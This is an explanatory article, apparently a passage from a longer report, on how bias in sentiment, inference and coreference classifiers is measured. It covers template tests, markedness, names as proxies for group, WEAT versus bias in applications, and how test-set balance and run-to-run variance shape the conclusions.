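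Kohankhaki and colleagues also used the first set of templates to prompt six models for the label without any fine-tuning. They tried a plain question, a prompt with nine labelled examples and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The results were noisier, but most showed the same pattern, so the film reviews were not its only cause, if they were a cause at all. The pattern seems to come from what the models learned in their original training.

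### The markedness hypothesis

The researchers suspect that the cause is markedness. American writers seldom mention that someone is white, so a language model's training text contains few ordinary sentences about a "White cartoonist". When a template adds the word "White", the sentence is unlike the training text, and the model may get it wrong for that reason.

If this is right, other groups that writers treat as the default should show the same pattern. Kohankhaki and colleagues tested this by prompting the models with templates about sexuality and gender. The models wrongly labeled sentences mentioning heterosexual people as negative more often than average, and as positive less often. Sentences about men showed the same tendency, but fewer of the differences were significant. Earlier research also found that language models pick up markedness from their training text.

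This evidence fits the hypothesis but does not establish it, because the associations of the word "White" could also explain the results. "A splendid show of Hispanic heritage" suggests a festival, while "a splendid show of White heritage" may make readers think of white nationalism, and a model could have learned the same association. If so, the model is responding more to what the phrase usually means than to how rare it is. The job descriptions have no such association, which may be why most models had little trouble with them.

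The measure also makes the cause harder to identify, because it compares each group with the average. A below-average rate of wrongly positive labels for "White" could equally come from a raised rate for the other groups, perhaps because the training text often mentions a person's minority background when celebrating an achievement. A high error rate for one group can also hide a problem for another. If a model wrongly calls 10% of sentences negative for five groups and 22% for "White", the average is 12%, and each of the five groups appears to be favoured by two percentage points.

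Text about African Americans often showed nearly the same pattern as text about white people. The numbers give no basis for accepting the first result as bias while dismissing the second as an artefact. Kohankhaki and colleagues say that confirming markedness as the cause would probably require training a large language model from scratch on text that names every group equally often, then repeating the tests. They have not done this because of the cost.

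They suggest several easier ways to reduce the distortion, such as including a version of each sentence that leaves race out or uses a neutral placeholder. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 5% of sentences about "a CEO" negative, 9% about "a Black CEO" and 12% about "a White CEO". Real texts about white executives mostly say "a CEO", and compared with those, texts that mention a Black CEO have nearly twice the error rate. Comparing only the "Black CEO" and "White CEO" figures would instead suggest a bias against white people. Using "a CEO" as the baseline is imperfect because the phrase can refer to anyone, and the tester has to know which group the model treats as the default.

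Another solution is to avoid inserting labels and use texts whose authors or subjects have stated their group elsewhere, for example in a profile. Training models on text from more countries might also help, because the default group differs from place to place. Newer models already had smaller gaps in wrongly negative labels. Averaged over the three template sets, the difference between the highest and lowest group rates was 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2.0 for Llama 3 8B. But Llama 3 still had one of the largest shortfalls in wrongly positive labels for "White" on the first set. The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading prompted models of 2026.

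### Flaws in benchmark sentences

A benchmark can contain sentences that do not test what its designers intended. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined the bias benchmarks StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. The first two compare the probabilities that a language model assigns to stereotyped and other sentences. The other two test coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. According to Seshadri and colleagues, the benchmarks contained unstated assumptions, ambiguities and inconsistencies, and it was often unclear what they measured or which behaviour they tested. Kohankhaki and colleagues also list poor definitions, logical failures, and sentences that sound unnatural because they name a default group.

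Suppose, for example, that a benchmark contrasts "My neighbour is a Kenyan runner" with "My neighbour is a Danish runner" and counts a model's preference for the first as stereotyping. The model might prefer it because of a stereotype or because news reports mention Kenyan runners more often. The benchmark also needs an explanation of why the association is harmful. Without one, a lower score could mean that the model relies less on stereotypes or that it has lost some information about athletics.

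Inference tests can have the same problem. For example, the neutral labels for "Alex" and "he" in the test by Sun and colleagues are debatable. The 2021 inventory did not measure how much the flaws change a model's overall score, so it does not show that earlier conclusions based on these benchmarks are wrong. The flaws do give testers a reason to read a sample of the sentences before trusting the overall score.

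### What a name signals

First names avoid the awkwardness of "a White cartoonist", but they signal several things at once. Gautam and colleagues write that names can indicate gender, religion, caste, tribe or stage of life, depending on the society. In Germany, people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Names also go in and out of fashion, so "Mildred" suggests an older woman to many English speakers.

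A gap between "Latoya" and "Katie" could therefore reflect race, class, age or some mixture of them. A tester could add names that people associate with poorer white families, and if these also scored lower, class would probably explain part of the gap. The gap could also reflect how familiar the model is with each name. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examines both the demographic attributes of names and the number of pieces a model splits them into. Models usually split rare names into more pieces, so this number can differ between groups even when a tester has tried to match everything else.

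Names are also unreliable indicators of a person's gender or race. Gautam and colleagues report that tools for inferring gender or race from names had overall error rates between 4.6% and 86%, and up to 100% for some subgroups. Such tools misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time, compared with less than 10% for people who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. If a study sorts real writers by name and the tool puts many of them in the wrong group, a real difference between the groups will look smaller than it is, or disappear.

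Template tests are less exposed to this problem because the tester chooses names with strong associations and does not need to guess anyone's identity. Their results are narrower, however, because American parents of different races give their children many of the same names. A test with "Jamel" and "Latoya" shows how a classifier responds to distinctively Black names. Low scores for those names are a problem for the people who have them, but the test does not show how the classifier would treat a Black man called Michael, whose name does not indicate his race.

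Gautam and colleagues ask researchers to decide whether they are studying names or people, and whether they care about a person's identity or how others perceive it. Perceived identity is usually the better choice for studying discrimination by a classifier that sees only text, because the classifier has no access to how people identify. Writers' own statements of their gender are better for a study of whether men's posts receive worse labels than women's.

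### Training the same classifier again

Fine-tuning is partly random, for instance in the order of the training examples. Seshadri and colleagues cite experiments by Amir, van de Meent and Wallace, who varied the random starting point, and by Qian and others, who kept it fixed. Both groups found that disparities varied substantially from one run to the next. Fixing the starting point does not remove all the variation because hardware and software can also introduce small differences.

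A few repeated runs make the uncertainty visible. With *n* runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average gap is

*m* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*,

where *m* is the average gap, *s* is its standard deviation across runs and *t* depends on *n*. With five runs *t* is 2.78, so a standard deviation of 2 percentage points gives an interval of about ±2.5 points. A researcher who trains each of two models once and finds gaps of 3 and 5 points has no good evidence that the first model is fairer.

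Kohankhaki and colleagues trained each model five times and reported such intervals. Some models' accuracy on template sentences varied considerably between runs. Llama 2 7B averaged 51% accuracy on the first set, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, while Llama 3 8B averaged 82%, with a standard deviation of 3.5. For their four smallest models, the researchers ran the training 15 times and kept the five most accurate versions, so the intervals for those models may understate the full variation.

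This uncertainty matters for claims about a kind of model or a training method. A company with one finished classifier does not need to know what another training run would have produced, but it must repeat the test after every update, because a new version with the same architecture and accuracy may have a different gap.

### Bias in word representations and in applications

If two tests measure the same bias, a classifier that does badly on one should usually do badly on the other. The largest body of evidence on this compares intrinsic tests, which examine how a model represents words, with extrinsic tests, which examine what an application does.

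The most common intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and the test measures how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For a word *w* and two lists *A* and *B*, such as male and female words, the association is

*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) − average cos(*w*, *b*),

with the averages taken over all words *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*. The result of the test is the average of *s* over one list of topic words (such as career words) minus its average over another (such as family words), divided by the standard deviation of *s* over both lists. Zero means that the two topics have the same average association with gender, although both could lean towards men, or both towards women.

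Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT results predict bias in use. They made some versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings less biased and others more biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They then built systems for coreference resolution in English and for hate speech detection in English and Spanish, and compared the systems' error gaps with the WEAT results.

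Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT and performance gaps held for every task, language and type of embedding. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with gender gaps in coreference with word2vec, but not with fastText. For English hate speech detection, changing the embeddings after training produced a positive correlation with one error gap, while changing the training text produced a negative one. With unmodified fastText embeddings, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, but with unmodified word2vec embeddings it was 4 points lower.

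Part of the disagreement came from the word lists. The standard lists connect gender with careers, mathematics and science, while the coreference test, WinoBias, is about particular jobs. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the experiment with WEAT lists drawn from the application tests, using 45 versions of each embedding.

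| Application test | Correlation with WEAT, standard lists | Correlation with WEAT, matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

With matched words, WEAT predicted bias in coreference well, so the earlier lack of correlation there arose mostly because the two tests measured different things. For hate speech, matching the words helped little. Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias, like WEAT, depends on links between particular words, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Sentiment is probably closer to hate speech in this respect, since "terrible" can appear in a favourable review, but this is an inference from a different task.

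Results for newer language models are similar. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared both types of measure across 19 models and found that they did not necessarily agree, even after correcting for mismatched metrics and noisy data. Katô and Miyao point out that none of the 19 models had undergone a procedure to reduce bias. If all the models were about equally biased, even two good tests might show little agreement, because there would be little variation between models to detect.

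### Noise or different questions

Low agreement does not always mean that two tests measure different things, because random error also lowers it. If *r* is the correlation that two error-free tests would have, the expected correlation between the real ones is

*r* × √(*R*₁*R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are their reliabilities. Two tests with a reliability of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.9 would have an observed correlation of only about 0.45. To bring the observed figure down to 0.2, both reliabilities would have to fall to about 0.22. A correlation near zero therefore means either that the tests are extremely noisy or that they measure largely different things.

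Both explanations are plausible for templates. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) compared bias measures for pretrained models such as BERT, and applied the same measure to templates from different studies. The templates were sentences such as "This is ___", which researchers had chosen because they seemed to carry almost no meaning. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reports that the choice of template greatly affected the results of this comparison, and that results from different templates correlated little. The comparison covered the models' internal associations, not the labels that finished classifiers assign, so it complements the rewording experiment by Seshadri and colleagues.

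Tests of sentiment classifiers can disagree about where the failures are. Asyrofi and colleagues found that templates produced a higher failure rate than edited real text with film-review models, but a lower one with tweet models. Both tests were probably right, and a developer should care most about the one that resembles the texts the classifier will receive.

### One classifier, three test sets

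Orgad and Belinkov show that changing only the mix of test examples can reverse a conclusion. They trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, in which over 90% of the nurses are women. They tested the same model on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, one made by removing examples and the other by repeating them.

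Across occupations, the gender gap in the model's results was correlated with the share of women in the training data. For the true positive rate (the share of, say, nurses that the model labelled as nurses), the correlation was 0.78 on the original set and 0.75 on both balanced sets. For precision (the share of people labelled nurses who were nurses), it was 0.71 on the original set but −0.80 and −0.89 on the balanced sets.

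Precision can change like this because it depends on how common each group is. The invented figures below are for a classifier that recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, and wrongly labels some people with other jobs as nurses.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses in the original test set | 900 | 100 |
| Nurses correctly recognised | 810 | 70 |
| Other people wrongly labelled nurses | 180 | 45 |
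| Precision on the original set | 82% | 61% |
| Precision with only 100 female nurses | 33% | 61% |

Removing 800 female nurses does not change how the classifier labels anyone who remains, and it still recognises 90% of the female nurses and 70% of the male nurses. But precision for women falls from well above the figure for men to well below it, because there are still 180 women wrongly labelled as nurses and now only 90 correctly labelled, down from 810.

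Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets for measuring bias in a model, which is sensible if the aim is to separate the model's behaviour from the make-up of the data. But a hospital that wants to know how often its own system's "nurse" label will be wrong needs a test set with the original proportions. The same issue arises in sentiment datasets whenever reviews of one group are more often positive than reviews of another.

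### Whether a repair carries over

A developer who finds a gap will usually try to remove it and run the test again. A better result may mean that the classifier has become fairer, or only that it now does well on that test. Orgad and Belinkov warn that improving an intrinsic score can create "an illusion of greater success than reality". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found this risk in their experiments, where making embeddings less biased did not reliably make either application fairer.

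For inference, there is some evidence that changing the word representations helps. When Dev and colleagues deleted the direction that separates "he" from "she", the share of correct labels on their occupation test rose by 12 to 13 percentage points. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, by contrast, expected this deletion to improve WEAT scores without affecting applications, because words with similar stereotypes stay close together afterwards. The test Dev and colleagues used depends directly on the link between a job and a gendered word, much like WinoBias, so such a repair is most likely to work there. The result does not show that the repaired classifier would do better on BBNLI-next, or even on a passive version of the same template.

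Training on new examples has improved accuracy on a closely related test. When Ziems and colleagues added dialect sentences generated by their program to the training data, accuracy on gold sets checked by dialect speakers rose, but only by 1.2 points for both sentiment and inference. The gold sets came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so spontaneous posts by dialect speakers would be a harder test.

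Other repairs have helped on one measure and hurt on another. Garg and colleagues found that hiding every identity term from a toxicity classifier removed the gap in its scores between sentences that differed only in those terms, but widened the gap between groups in how many toxic comments it detected. Wang and colleagues found that instructing prompted models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising when a group difference was relevant.

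Repairs are also hard to compare because most have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness. Han and colleagues describe a common way to choose a setting, which is to pick the one closest to an ideal point with the best accuracy and fairness. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the ideal is 1 on both. Repair A, at one setting, has an accuracy of 0.85 and a fairness score of 0.80, and repair B has 0.80 and 0.88. Their distances from the ideal are 0.25 and 0.23, so B looks better. At a stronger setting, A might reach 0.82 and 0.87, with a distance of 0.22, and look better than B. Han and colleagues therefore propose comparing repairs across the whole range of settings, by measuring the area under the curve that plots accuracy against fairness. This is a better comparison, but the fairness score still comes from a particular test and has that test's faults.

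### What an imperfect test can show

Although Seshadri and colleagues criticize templates, they call them a "convenient and helpful diagnostic tool". A single clear failure can be useful even if the test is a poor measure of bias overall. If a classifier labels "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" as negative, the label is wrong whether the cause is prejudice, markedness or something else, and a developer can look for the cause and fix it.

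Failing a bias test is much stronger evidence of bias than passing is of its absence. Suppose half of all classifiers have a serious bias, and a test fails 60% of those but only 5% of the others. A classifier that fails then has a 92% chance of being biased, while one that passes still has a 30% chance. Katô and Miyao observed bias despite a passing result. Even when WEAT was zero with the matched word lists, the coreference system still scored about 0.1 higher (on a 0 to 1 scale) on stereotyped sentences than on sentences that went against the stereotype.

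Failing a test is good evidence of bias only if unbiased classifiers seldom fail it. Suppose half of all classifiers are biased and the test fails 60% of them. If a quirk of the templates made it also fail 40% of the unbiased classifiers, a failure would raise the chance of bias only from 50% to 60%. A tester can guard against this by rewording the sentence, removing the mention of the group and substituting several other groups. If the label stays wrong in every version, the fault is real but may have nothing to do with the group. If it is wrong for only one group across many wordings, bias is a much better explanation.

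Seshadri and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a model should be able to do, and writing many varied examples to test each ability. They point to HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detectors, whose designers identified 29 such abilities through research and interviews with experts. A similar set for sentiment could test separately whether a classifier recognises praise of a group, criticism of it and neutral mentions of it, so a developer would know which the classifier failed to recognise.
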